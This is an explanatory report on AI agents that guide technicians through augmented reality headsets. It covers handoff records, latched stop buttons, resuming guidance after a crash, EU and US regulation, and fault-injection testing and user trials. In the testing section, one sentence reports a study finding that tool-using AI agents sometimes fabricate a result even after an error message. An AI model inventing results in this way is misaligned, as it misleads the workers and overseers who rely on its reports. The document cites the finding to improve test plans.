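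Twelve people tried the system in a campus kitchen. Each made microwave scrambled eggs with one assistant and a scented candle with the other. Both assistants used the same model, camera and instructions, but one had no graph and displayed only the current step. The researchers left out some materials and supplied misleading ones, such as cocoa powder in place of pepper.

| Measure | With graph | Without graph |
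|---|---|---|
| Understanding of task structure, out of 7 | 6.00 | 4.25 |
| Awareness of progress, out of 7 | 6.17 | 4.17 |
| Actions identified correctly | 90% | 69% |
| Completed actions recognised | 90% | 46% |
| False reports of a skipped step | 5 | 45 |
| Actions wrongly marked complete | 18 | 2 |

The graph improved most of these measures without a significant increase in reported effort, but the last row shows a risk for handoffs. By the researchers' counts, the system with the graph correctly recognised about 84 completed actions and wrongly marked another 18 as complete, so roughly one in six of its "complete" marks was false. Its code doesn't reopen a completed action unless a later error invalidates it, so a false mark can stay until the end of the job. Someone who inherits such a graph should treat the marks as the agent's estimates and look for separate evidence before relying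 on them.

The study tested whether people could follow the assistant's estimate while it guided them, but nobody took over a half-finished task after a failure. The participants were university volunteers with an average age of 24, and the researchers designed each task to take less than 15 minutes. They acknowledge that they have better evidence for how well supported people felt than for how well people recovered from errors. They also point out that a camera can detect hidden conditions such as temperature only indirectly, which is also true of pressure inside a pump housing.

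### What hospitals learned from structured handoffs

Much larger trials of structured handoffs come from medicine. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, followed junior doctors at nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. The doctors learned to hand over patients in a fixed order known as I-PASS, giving the severity of the illness, a patient summary, a list of actions, and plans for what might go wrong. The receiving doctor then restated the main points. The handoff programme also included workshops, role play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign.

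The researchers compared six months before the programme with six months after it, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm barely changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were easier to treat. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old methods, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. The programme also had so many parts that the format's share of the improvement is unknown. At three of the nine sites, errors didn't fall significantly even though the handoffs improved. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) later examined 705 electronic handoffs and found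 a similar pattern. Eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months, but readmission rates didn't change significantly.

These studies are most relevant to the replacement worker, who also inherits a job from another person. The departing doctor can usually answer questions, whereas a crashed agent can't, and neither doctor has to read the handoff while operating a valve. I-PASS's restatement and its plan for what might go wrong still seem worth borrowing. The restatement is already the fourth step of the sequence above, but the pump record lacks such a plan. An extra line there could give the safe stopping point that the plant engineers chose for this stage of the job.

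Workers also have to keep using the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the most evident limitation of I-PASS and cites a study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96%. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* says it is less clear whether more experienced doctors will keep using it. An experienced pump technician might also skip a form, which is another reason to have the headset fill it in.

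### How much to explain before the person acts

A driver who suddenly has to steer has no time for a two-minute briefing. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments that measured how long drivers took to respond to a hazard or a request to take over. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels about 82 metres. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

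Much of that range reflects how much time drivers had. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and saw no need to hurry. Drivers who were holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer than others in the same experiments, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. Indicating the hazard's location in the request made almost no difference to the average time. It may still have helped drivers choose a better response, but Zhang and colleagues analysed only speed.

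Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that times on the road can differ substantially from those in simulators. The averages also leave out people who never responded, so they make drivers look faster than they were. They apply even less to the technician at the pump, who has to work out which valves are closed, while a driver resumes a familiar skill with the road in front of her. The figure of 2.72 seconds is therefore no guide to how long the technician needs.

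The right amount of context depends on what happens while she reads. The record above has about 120 words, which take half a minute to read at four words a second. If the drain is shut and the motor locked, that delay does little harm, and reading the record could keep her from opening the drain while the discharge valve is still open. If water is already pouring onto the floor, she should act before reading it.

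The headset can handle both situations by showing a short version first: "Stopped. Discharge valve V-13 not confirmed. Gauge last seen at 2 bar. Leave the bolts alone." This takes about four seconds to read, and the full record can open when she asks for it. In the *RegulAR* study, six people using a simpler assistant similarly wanted a brief notice of a problem, with the explanation available on request. To choose what goes into the short version, the system can rank entries by how uncertain they are and how much harm a mistake would do. The padlock entry matters a great deal but is supported by a photograph, so it can wait for the full record.

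A driver's head-up display should go further and show only "guidance off", with a tone. The rest can wait until the car has stopped.

### The privacy cost of keeping video

Video of the whole job would show more than any written record. For example, it could show whether the discharge wheel turned all the way. But it would also capture passing colleagues, passwords on screens, private conversations, and every time the technician worked slowly or made a mistake. A visitor in the pump room probably hasn't agreed to be recorded, even if the technician has.

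Most of the value lies in a few pictures. The headset could save one still image whenever somebody confirms a step, cropped to the valve and its tag. Ten one-megabyte images take up 10 megabytes, while two hours of video at five megabits per second take up 4.5 gigabytes. The headset could also hold the last two minutes of video in temporary memory and keep them only after a stop. In the pump example, those two minutes would show the misplaced arrow but not the discharge valve, which the agent misjudged five minutes before the stop. A still image from each inferred step would show the valve.

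If every stop sends a video to her manager, the technician has a reason not to press the stop button, and that could do more harm than losing the footage. The plant could let her use the recording for the handoff and then delete it within days, unless someone was hurt or she asks for an investigation. Investigators would then lose evidence about stops that seemed harmless at the time. This matters because a run of harmless stops is often the first sign of a faulty agent. The text log would still show where and when the stops happened.

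### Bringing guidance back

Half an hour later, the supplier has restarted the agent and the technician wants to use the arrows again. In the meantime, she has found the discharge valve half open, closed it, opened the drain and watched the gauge fall to zero. If the agent resumes from the state it had at 10:42, it will tell her to open the drain, which is already open.

Repeating a finished step can do damage. In the kitchen study, the assistant without a graph kept telling one participant to add milk after it was already in the eggs, and the mixture ended up too thin. On the pump, a worker who follows "open the valve a quarter turn" twice opens it half a turn, which could be dangerous.

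The headset first has to re-establish registration. The technician looks at the printed marker near the valves so the headset can check that its map of the room still lines up. If a replacement worker is now wearing the headset, an optical display also needs recalibrating, because the correct place for an arrow depends on where the wearer's eyes are.

Next, the agent has to observe the scene again. Every step in the record goes back to "unverified", including those she had confirmed, and the headset prompts her to look at each valve in turn. The agent can use remembered object positions, such as those in TIM's 3D memory, to decide where to look, but it can't rely on them to determine what is there, because other people may have worked on the pump while the headset was off.

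The agent then compares what it finds with the record and asks about the differences.

| Item | Record at the stop | Found on return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suction valve V-12 | Closed | Switch reads "closed" | Step stands |
| Discharge valve V-13 | Closed (inferred) | She says it was half open and she closed it | New entry under her name |
| Drain valve V-14 | Shut | Camera shows it open, and she confirms | Step complete |
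| Gauge | 2 bar | Dial reads zero | New reading replaces the old one |
| Padlock | On the switch | Out of view, in the next room | No further steps until she checks |

Her account is evidence too, but it can be wrong, particularly after an interruption. If she says V-12 is closed while its switch reads "open", guidance should stay off until someone has looked at the valve again. The agent shouldn't pick whichever answer fits its plan. *RegulAR*'s rule that completed actions stay complete would also be unsafe here, because she may have reopened a valve for a good reason while the agent was off.

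The last step before guidance resumes is to get the consent of the person now in charge of the task. The headset shows the agreed state of the pump and the next instruction as plain text, without an arrow. That person accepts or corrects what is shown, then starts the guidance with a separate action. If a replacement worker has taken over, he decides whether to resume, even though the technician pressed stop.

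He needs to know why she pressed it. A restart may not have fixed whatever made the agent confuse V-12 with V-14, so the next arrow could point to the wrong valve again. Unless someone has found and fixed the cause, the headset should show at most text with tag numbers for the rest of the job. He should also be free to decline the guidance. The checks take a minute or two, so finishing from the paper checklist may be quicker if only a couple of steps remain.

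## What law and safety standards require

Whether the law requires a manufacturer to build a latched stop or a handoff record depends mostly on what it sells the headset for. The HoloLens 2 is a general-purpose computer when it shows a technician how to replace a seal, but it becomes part of a medical device when it runs VisAR. Novarad's *510(K) Summary* describes VisAR as software that guides surgeons as they place screws in the spine.

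Manufacturers must follow the law, but standards such as ISO 13850 are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an approved "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law, and a company can depart from the guidance if it can justify another approach.

### The stop button in the AI Act

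The EU's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*) comes close to requiring an emergency stop for guidance, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse the output, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

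The words "safe state" should rule out simply cutting the power to a pass-through headset. The article doesn't require the stop to latch, the restart to be a separate action, or the wearer to have the stop button. The duty is towards whoever has been assigned oversight, so a hospital could put a colleague at a tablet in charge and leave the surgeon without a stop button. The duty also applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

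*Article 15*, on the same European Commission site, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It lists backup or fail-safe plans only as something that redundancy "may include", so a manufacturer could comply without any reduced modes if it achieved resilience another way. It does require the system's accuracy to be stated in the instructions for use. A buyer could use that figure to estimate how often an arrow will be wrong, provided the manufacturer measured the accuracy of the guidance shown to users and not just of object recognition.

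### When an overlay is high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes some uses in employment and critical infrastructure. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended this test in July 2026. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of "user assistance" is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A guidance overlay that points to a coffee machine is therefore not a safety component, but one that points to a valve on a pressurised pump may be.

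The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts incorrect outputs, loss of function and late responses as failures. In an overlay system, these include a wrong arrow, a crashed agent and a stale instruction. The draft's examples of AI that is a safety component because its failure is dangerous all control equipment, such as lift doors, a car's steering and a crop sprayer. None is a display that misleads its user into causing damage. A display could still qualify, because the draft treats enabling a hazardous operation as endangerment, and an instruction such as "loosen the bolts" can enable one.

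The draft dates from May 2026, before the Omnibus became law. Its companion on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act don't apply to every high-risk overlay. They apply directly to medical devices and radio equipment, but for cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to each sector's own rules.

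| Product | Main binding rules | Do Articles 14 and 15 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical headset | EU medical device law; FDA rules in the United States | Yes in the EU if the AI is high-risk, from 2 August 2028 |
| Factory headset | Radio equipment and workplace safety law, plus the Machinery Regulation if it performs a safety function | Usually not, but from 2 December 2027 if its purpose is in Annex III |
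| Car windscreen display | Vehicle approval rules | Not directly, though future vehicle rules must take them into account |
| Consumer glasses | Radio equipment and general product safety law | Usually not |

The two dates come from the Omnibus, which postponed the Annex III duties from August 2026. A product model already on sale by its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, so a surgical headset launched in July 2028 could stay on the market for years without meeting the duties. It is unclear whether replacing the agent's language model would count as a significant change, which matters a great deal for products whose AI changes every few months. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

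Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act apply most clearly to surgical headsets, because EU law normally requires an outside assessment of software that informs treatment. But the Commission can limit how they apply to these headsets where medical device law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

### A headset that moves nothing

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The regulation defines machinery mainly as an assembly with a drive system and at least one moving part. A headset that only shows a technician which valve to close isn't machinery, even if the technician is working on a dangerous pump.

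The headset can also come under the regulation as a safety component. The regulation covers any component, even one that is only software, that a company sells separately to perform a safety function on a machine. Step-by-step instructions for replacing a seal would probably not qualify, but software that warns a worker when a robot arm is about to cross her workspace might. An overlay sold as part of a complete robot installation could be assessed along with the robot.

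For AI in machinery, the Omnibus requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes this as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, but cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime, but the AI Act's stop-button requirement has no direct equivalent yet for an overlay on a machine.

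Annex III could apply to the pump headset sooner. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the annex's areas, which include employment and critical infrastructure, the latter covering safety components used in supplying water. Guidance for replacing one seal may be too loosely connected to running the water supply to qualify. A headset that scored the technician's speed for her manager would more clearly qualify, and it would need a stop button because it monitors an employee rather than because the pump is under pressure.

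An outside body usually has to check that a headset for areas with explosive gas can't ignite the gas. Because of that requirement, a literal reading of the AI Act's test could make guidance software high-risk on that headset but not on an ordinary one, even when the software gives the same instructions for the same valves.

### Surgical guidance in the United States

The FDA regulates surgical guidance headsets as medical devices. One of them, the ARVIS Surgical Navigation System, helps surgeons position hip and knee implants. According to a device summary on Innolitics, a site that reproduces FDA documents, cameras in an eyepiece measure the positions of trackers on the patient and the instruments, software calculates where the instruments are relative to the patient's anatomy, and a stereo display in the same eyepiece shows the results. RegDataLab's *510(k) K243980* gives the official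 description of this kind of device, which augments the user's field of view with stereoscopic images.

The FDA cleared ARVIS in July 2021 and a revised version in March 2025. Clearance means the agency found the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The 2025 revision let the surgeon's team press on-screen buttons from a tablet, as an alternative to gaze and voice. According to the summary on Innolitics, the manufacturer submitted software tests and didn't need clinical tests. That is reasonable for a few remote buttons, but the 2025 clearance therefore adds no evidence about whether surgeons notice a wrong overlay.

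The cleared use comes with a caution that surgeons shouldn't rely on the augmented picture alone for position, and should always use it with the navigation information the system displays. Comparing two sources is good practice, but both seem to depend on the same cameras and trackers here, so it would be more likely to expose a drawing error than a tracking error.

FDA guidance from 2016 on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, is more relevant to overlays. It recommends that manufacturers identify the tasks in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm, then watch intended users, usually at least 15 per user group, perform them under realistic conditions. For an overlay, these tasks would include noticing a misplaced outline and removing it. The guidance is voluntary, but the law requires manufacturers to validate their designs. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality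 rules have incorporated ISO 13485, a voluntary standard for medical device manufacturers, which made it legally binding.

Manufacturers also have duties after a sale, including reporting certain injuries and malfunctions. In April 2026, the maker of the ARVIS surgical navigation system began a recall because an instrument part and four types of tracker may show early wear or corrosion on an exposed magnet. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ARVIS Surgical Navigation System* (2026) lists 69 affected units and attributes the problem to the device's design. It reports no incorrect guidance or injuries. Hospitals could keep using instruments that showed no such fault, and the manufacturer reminded them to inspect each one before use.

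This is an ordinary post-market correction, and the remedy suits the problem because people can see corrosion. If an update made an agent prone to confusing two valves, people couldn't find the fault by inspection. The manufacturer would have to find it in logs or complaints, then withdraw the update or switch off the function remotely.

### Cars: with and without a malfunction

Two voluntary standards cover different hazards of a windscreen display. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the design can't handle a situation or because drivers misuse the display in a foreseeable way. Carmakers commonly require their suppliers to comply with both.

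ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a memory fault that freezes a turn arrow and leads the driver to take the wrong exit. Hazards can also arise when every component is working as designed, for example when software mistakes a wet tar seam for a lane marking and draws the arrow across it. These fall under ISO 21448. An AI agent that confidently picks the wrong valve is the same kind of failure. A company that followed only ISO 26262 could therefore have excellent heartbeats and watchdogs and still miss the mistakes most particular to AI.

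ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the driving situation occurs, and how easily the driver can control the outcome. Warden and colleagues found that people often follow wrong arrows. Their participants weren't driving, but the finding is a reason to test the assumption that drivers can ignore a windscreen arrow before using it to justify a low rating.

In the EU, the Commission's draft guidelines use lane assistance as an example of a safety component, because a car that steers unexpectedly can cause a collision. An arrow on a display doesn't steer the car, but it can prompt the driver to steer. Whether the same reasoning extends to such a display is an open question, as it is for the pump.

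### The gap for consumer glasses

The AI Act doesn't exempt consumer glasses, but they usually fall outside its high-risk rules because they don't meet the condition that a product must require outside assessment. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, EU radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess the product's safety themselves, without mandatory standards. Under the Omnibus, an outside assessment required only for other risks, such as radio interference, doesn't count.

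The glasses in the Dutch test that falsely announced an ambulance would therefore probably not be high-risk. General product safety law still requires consumer products to be safe, and authorities can act against dangerous ones. But under that law, manufacturers decide whether a product needs a stop control, an expiry time or a notice that guidance has failed in order to be safe.

The gap exists because the rules regulate the product rather than the task. The same glasses can guide someone through a recipe or work on a fuse box. If the manufacturer advertised them for electrical repairs, it would be harder to argue that bad advice was harmless, but the glasses still wouldn't meet the second condition without the outside assessment.

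### Should the law set a time limit?

Articles 14 and 15 give no maximum time for clearing an overlay. Instead of setting a universal limit, ISO 26262 has the manufacturer work out how long a fault can last before it could lead to a dangerous event, so that the safety mechanism can act sooner. Particular products may still have limits. For example, the FDA has a separate category for video see-through surgical headsets and can attach binding "special controls" to a category.

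Regulators sometimes set time limits for displays. In the United States, a car's reversing camera must show its picture within two seconds of the start of reversing, and the rule also limits how long the picture can stay up once the car moves forward. A similar limit for overlays would be easy to test and hard to dispute. Without one, a manufacturer could claim to have a stop button even if a guidance arrow took two seconds to disappear. A driver at motorway speed would travel about 60 metres in that time. Buyers are unlikely to discover the delay before they need the button.

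A single time limit would not suit every use, however, because a technician standing still can tolerate a longer delay than a driver can. A limit on how long the display takes to clear would also not cover the slower parts of a stop, such as finding the button. If badly written, it could give manufacturers a reason to cut power to a pass-through headset, which would block the wearer's view. No limit on the stop would help a user who trusts a wrong arrow and never presses the button.

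A better rule would require manufacturers to publish how long the overlay takes to disappear after a stop command, measured with the agent hung and the network disconnected, and to show that the wearer can still see afterwards. Regulators could then set maximum times for particular uses, starting with driving and surgery. The requirement to publish should also cover consumer glasses, since their manufacturers can't know what buyers will use them for. This would add some cost to cheap glasses used mostly for tasks like translating menus, but the test needs little more than a high-speed camera and a way to crash the agent.

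## Testing stops, reduced modes and handoffs

Ordinary use seldom tests the stop button, the reduced modes or the handoff record. To learn whether they work, a manufacturer has to cause failures on purpose, measure what reaches the wearer's eye, and watch how people cope.

### Turning hazards into requirements

No system can fail a test of a requirement such as "guidance must stop promptly", because the requirement doesn't define "promptly". A better approach is to start from a way the technician could get hurt and work towards a measurable number. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any standard.

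| Hazard | Illustrative requirement | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| She follows a wrong arrow after pressing stop | No guidance pixel remains 200 ms after the button's contact opens | High-speed camera |
| A battery change brings stopped guidance back | None returns in 100 battery changes without a reset and a start | Camera left running |
| She acts on an old instruction after the agent crashes | No instruction stays up more than 1.1 s after the capture of the frame behind it | Camera, with a clock in the headset's view |
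| An arrow drifts towards a valve 10 cm away | Arrows disappear before the error reaches 5 cm | Camera at the eye's position, and a ruler |
| A stop blinds the wearer of a pass-through headset | The view of the room never freezes or goes dark for more than 50 ms | High-speed camera |
| A replacement worker trusts an unchecked valve | Nine in ten new readers name that valve within 30 s | Stopwatch |

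The button, compositor and display together need about 50 milliseconds by the earlier estimate, so a limit of 200 milliseconds leaves a wide margin. The technician walks 28 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres in the same time, so a driver's display may need a stricter limit.

*Fault Injection Analysis for Automotive Safety and Security*, a software vendor's slide deck, lists a system's reaction time and how long it can tolerate a fault among the objectives of fault testing under ISO 26262.

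Testers also need to define "guidance pixel" before they start. For example, it could be any pixel that differs from the same scene with guidance switched off, apart from the "guidance stopped" notice and any permitted warnings. *Repository-Aware Metamorphic Relation Generation for Augmented Reality Applications using Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an augmented reality application's correct output can depend on lighting, surfaces and camera movement, so testers struggle to specify it precisely. With this definition, a stop is easier to test than most of augmented reality, because the correct output is only the scene, the notice and any permitted warnings.

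### Timing the display from outside

The headset's log records when the compositor issued the command to remove the arrow, which may be 18 milliseconds after the press. The arrow could still be visible at that point, because the screen could be showing an older picture, or one eye's screen could clear while the other doesn't.

*Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta measured the delay in a pass-through headset they built. They stamped each row of camera data with its time, then checked the result with a camera that takes 1,920 pictures a second, because the graphics driver or operating system could in theory misreport the display's timing. Their lowest stable delay from camera to display was 1.6 milliseconds, compared with a typical 30 to 60 milliseconds in commercial headsets.

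To time a stop in the same way, a tester can wire a small lamp to the button's contact, place it in the camera's view, and count the frames between the lamp's change and the last trace of the arrow. At 1,920 frames per second, the result is accurate to about half a millisecond. A phone that records 240 frames per second is accurate to about 4 milliseconds, which is good enough to check a 200-millisecond limit.

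A light sensor can replace the camera. *Novel Approach to Measure Motion-To-Photon and Mouth-To-Ear Latency* (2018) describes both methods for measuring how quickly a display responds to movement. A sensor taped over a test arrow can time thousands of presses without anyone counting video frames, but it would miss a label left in a corner. Many headset screens flash each frame briefly and stay dark in between, so a few dark milliseconds don't prove the arrow has gone. The tester should wait for at least ten dark frames in a row, then keep recording for a minute in case the arrow returns.

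On an optical see-through display, the camera has to sit where the wearer's eye would be. A screenshot is not a substitute, because its overlay lines up differently from what the viewer perceives. *Visualizing a Digital Twin for Operators in High-Mix Low-Volume Manufacturing* (Van den Bergh and Alonso Luis, 2025) notes this difference in its own HoloLens 2 picture.

The slowest press matters more than the average. If 99 presses take 40 milliseconds each and one takes two seconds, the average is about 60 milliseconds, well within the limit, even though one arrow stayed up for ten times the limit.

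### Published fault injection on augmented reality

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to find out how a system responds. Little published work applies it to augmented reality. Gu, Rojas and Shin (2025), in *Software Testing for Extended Reality Applications*, found 34 studies of testing for augmented and virtual reality software. They list 14 test techniques, none of which is fault injection, although one study used network tools to imitate attacks. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering Practice in the Virtual Reality/Augmented Reality Software Life Cycle*, cite an analysis of 314 open-source virtual reality projects, 79% of which had no automated tests.

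*Evaluating the Effects of Tracker Reliability and Field of View* is one early exception. It simulated augmented reality inside virtual reality and briefly switched off the overlay while people followed a target, to imitate sensor dropouts.

In *Understanding Sensor Vulnerabilities in Industrial XR Tracking*, Saha and Absur (2026) damaged recorded camera and motion sensor data before it reached OpenVINS, a program that estimates a headset's position. A configuration file set each fault's type, start, duration and severity, and the fault-injection software logged every fault with an exact timestamp. They then compared the path estimated from the damaged data with the path from undamaged data.

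| Fault begins at | Average error, 2.5 s without camera pictures | Average error, 1 s of amplified motion sensor noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 12.5 cm | 3,982 m |
| 30 s | 2.6 cm | 686 m |
| 50 s | 0.6 cm | 46 m |

Saha and Absur conclude that motion sensor faults deserve more attention because they produced errors of up to kilometres in a workspace three metres square. For the pump, smaller errors may be more dangerous, because an arrow that is off by 12 centimetres could appear to mark the wrong valve correctly, while one that is off by a kilometre will disappear from view or look obviously wrong.

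They attribute the larger errors from early faults to the longer path that remained. But in another of their tests, a camera blackout that began at 25 seconds caused an average error of 22 centimetres, more than one of the same length that began at 5 seconds. The error may depend as much on what the camera was doing when the blackout began as on how much of the path was left.

The recording came from a small drone, and the study involved no display or wearer. Its results may also be specific to OpenVINS. *Benchmarking Visual-Inertial Odometry in Subterranean Environments Under Sensor Degradation* (2026) likewise found OpenVINS very sensitive to motion sensor faults underground, but programs of a different design coped better with gradual sensor drift.

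### A fault plan for the pump

The table lists faults for the pump job and the response testers should expect to each. Testers should write down the expected response before the test, so that the result can't influence what they accept as correct.

| Fault | Expected display | Expected mode | Expected record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the agent while an arrow is up | Arrow gone within 1.1 s of its last frame, then "Agent disconnected. Checklist only." | Checklist | Last instruction, last renewal, "lease expired" |
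| Freeze the agent's output but keep its heartbeat going | The same, although heartbeats still arrive | Checklist | Heartbeat normal, evidence too old |
| Delay "open valve" so that it arrives after the newer "keep closed" | "Keep closed" throughout | Arrows | Late message discarded, with the reason |
| Shift the headset's map of the room by 6 cm | No arrows, "Position lost. Check the tag." | Text | Error measured at the marker |
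| Send "loosen the bolts" while the suction valve's switch reads "open" | The instruction never appears, "Step uncertain. Find your place in the list." | Checklist | Blocked instruction and switch reading |
| Send "open drain valve" while the discharge valve, which has no switch, is open | The wrong instruction appears without a warning | Arrows | Instruction and the evidence behind it |
| Cut the network after offering the job to the expert but before he confirms | "Expert disconnected. You are in charge. Checklist only." | Checklist | Full copy on the headset, handoff marked "not confirmed" |
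| Press stop during each fault above | No guidance after 200 ms, then "guidance stopped" | Off | Press, removal time, new session number |

The instruction to open the drain is a plausible wrong step that this system can't detect. Including it in the plan documents the gap and gives the later user trial a realistic error for people to catch. The lease would also fail to catch a frozen agent that puts new timestamps on an old judgement.

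After each stop, the testers should clear the fault and check that the view stays empty until someone resets and restarts the guidance. They should also vary when they press the stop, because a fault may appear only if the press coincides with a lease renewal or a mode change.

A test in which the fault never happened looks like a pass, so the pump's testers need proof that the agent froze. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages between cooperating AI agents. Some runs ended too early for the fault to occur, so the researchers compared each original message with the delivered one and counted a fault only if it had reached its target.

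Zhou and colleagues also found that 20.7% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate signal. The share rose to 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing, because the rest still looked valid. For example, "Open the drain once the gauge reads zero" could lose its last five words and still look like an instruction. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes how agents that use software tools sometimes invent a result even after an error message. A cut-off reply gives them no error to react to. The plan should therefore include shortened instructions and sensor readings.

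Other fields offer useful test methods. GM built a virtual camera that feeds a vehicle's camera system frozen pictures and pictures with missing lines. A headset maker could use a virtual camera to freeze the view of a gauge. *Dependability Assessment of the Android OS through Fault Injection* (2019) describes four ways to disturb a phone's software services: return an error, stall, corrupt the data or withhold a resource. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) replaces correct tool results with wrong but plausible ones. It introduces its other faults on a repeatable schedule so that developers can compare two designs under the same conditions.

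Tests that deliberately cause failures usually judge success by server measures such as response times and error rates, according to *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026). For an overlay, these measures could all be normal while an outdated arrow stays in view, so each test has to include a picture of the display.

### Simulation, bench, trial and field

A simulation can run the whole fault plan thousands of times overnight, varying the timing slightly in each run. But it contains only what its developers put in. Arya's simulator, for example, supplied the correct position of every pedestrian. Recorded video is more realistic but can't respond to what the wearer does. *TARIPlay* (2026) tested four augmented reality applications by replaying video and timing its gestures to suit the surfaces in view. It reached 55.8% of code branches on average, up from 42.0%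 with the existing approach, so nearly half went untested.

On a test bench, a mechanical finger can press the button of a real headset in front of a camera. This shows whether the switch, latch and screens work, including when the headset is hot or its battery is low. Finding out whether a technician would press the button requires a supervised trial, which can cover only a few people and equipment that can't hurt them.

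Field monitoring can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test, such as a reflective tank that disrupts tracking every afternoon, but it undercounts silent failures because neither the headset nor the wearer reports them. To calculate a failure rate, the manufacturer also has to record hours of use and instructions shown.

None of these methods can replace the others. *Management of Tracking for Industrial AR Setups* argues that practical tests alone are either too expensive or not general enough to validate a complex tracking system. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) identifies the lack of realism in artificial faults as a significant gap. A real agent may slow down for ten minutes before it crashes, so testers should add faults from field logs to the test plan.

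### A user trial with unannounced failures

Suppose researchers want to know whether leases, notices and reduced modes keep people safe when the agent freezes. They randomly assign 80 technicians to two groups. Everyone gets the same headset, training and job on a mock pump. The agent guides them correctly for 25 steps, long enough for them to start trusting it, and then freezes with "gauge at zero, loosen the bolts" on the panel. The mock gauge then rises to 2 bar.

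For one group, the headset removes the instruction and switches to the checklist. For the comparison group, it leaves the instruction up, as a headset without leases would. A comparison with paper instructions would instead test whether people should wear the headset at all.

The main measure is how many people touch the bolts while the gauge shows pressure. The researchers also record how long each person takes to react, which valves they touch, whether they can say which steps remain unverified, and whether they leave the pump in a safe state. Stops during correct guidance count as false alarms. As with the driver takeover times, the average reaction time leaves out anyone who never reacts, so the researchers should also report the share of people who reacted.

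Only the first failure is truly unexpected, so the researchers should take the main result from it. This avoids the flaw that Hults and colleagues found in the surgical experiments. The researchers can test later failures, such as the wrong drain instruction or a lost connection during a handoff, in separate exploratory tests.

With 40 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80% in the share who avoid the bolts. It would need nearly 400 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%.

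A hidden researcher can play the agent so that it fails at the same step for every participant. Van den Bergh and Alonso Luis did this with six assembly workers, whose headsets appeared to track their progress automatically. They warned the workers that the tracking might make mistakes, but some still hesitated to move to the next step by hand, while others hurried ahead and missed instructions. This method makes the interface easier to study but doesn't show how often the real agent fails.

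Uncontrolled tracking errors could also distort the result. Mulloni, Grubert and colleagues discuss how tracking technology has compromised their own user studies. The researchers should record the registration error throughout, so that they don't blame the frozen agent when a drifting arrow leads a person to touch the wrong valve.

The mock pump should have no pressure, no water and no power to its motor, with a computer moving the gauge's needle. Camacho-Fidalgo and colleagues also used harmless stand-ins in their mock ship, with a printed picture for a spill and a black surface for a hole. They gave participants safety training and hard hats, and a team member stood at the edge of the room to prevent accidents. Three minutes into the job, an alarm went off, and participants had to deal with it before returning to their task. The team didn't inject guidance faults, but the same kind of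 interruption could test whether people can resume a half-finished job.

An ethics committee should review the test plan. The consent form can tell participants that the researchers will stage failures, but not when or how. This warning makes people somewhat more alert, but hiding the possibility would be harder to justify. Participants also need a phrase that ends the trial at once, separate from the headset's stop button, so that nobody mistakes a real emergency for a staged one.

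The researchers should debrief participants immediately afterward, explaining what they did and why, then let each participant carry out the step correctly so that no one takes a wrong habit back to work. Participants should be able to withdraw their data, and employers should receive only group results. The researchers can ask participants not to tell colleagues about the failure until the trial is over.

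### What 3,000 successful stops can prove

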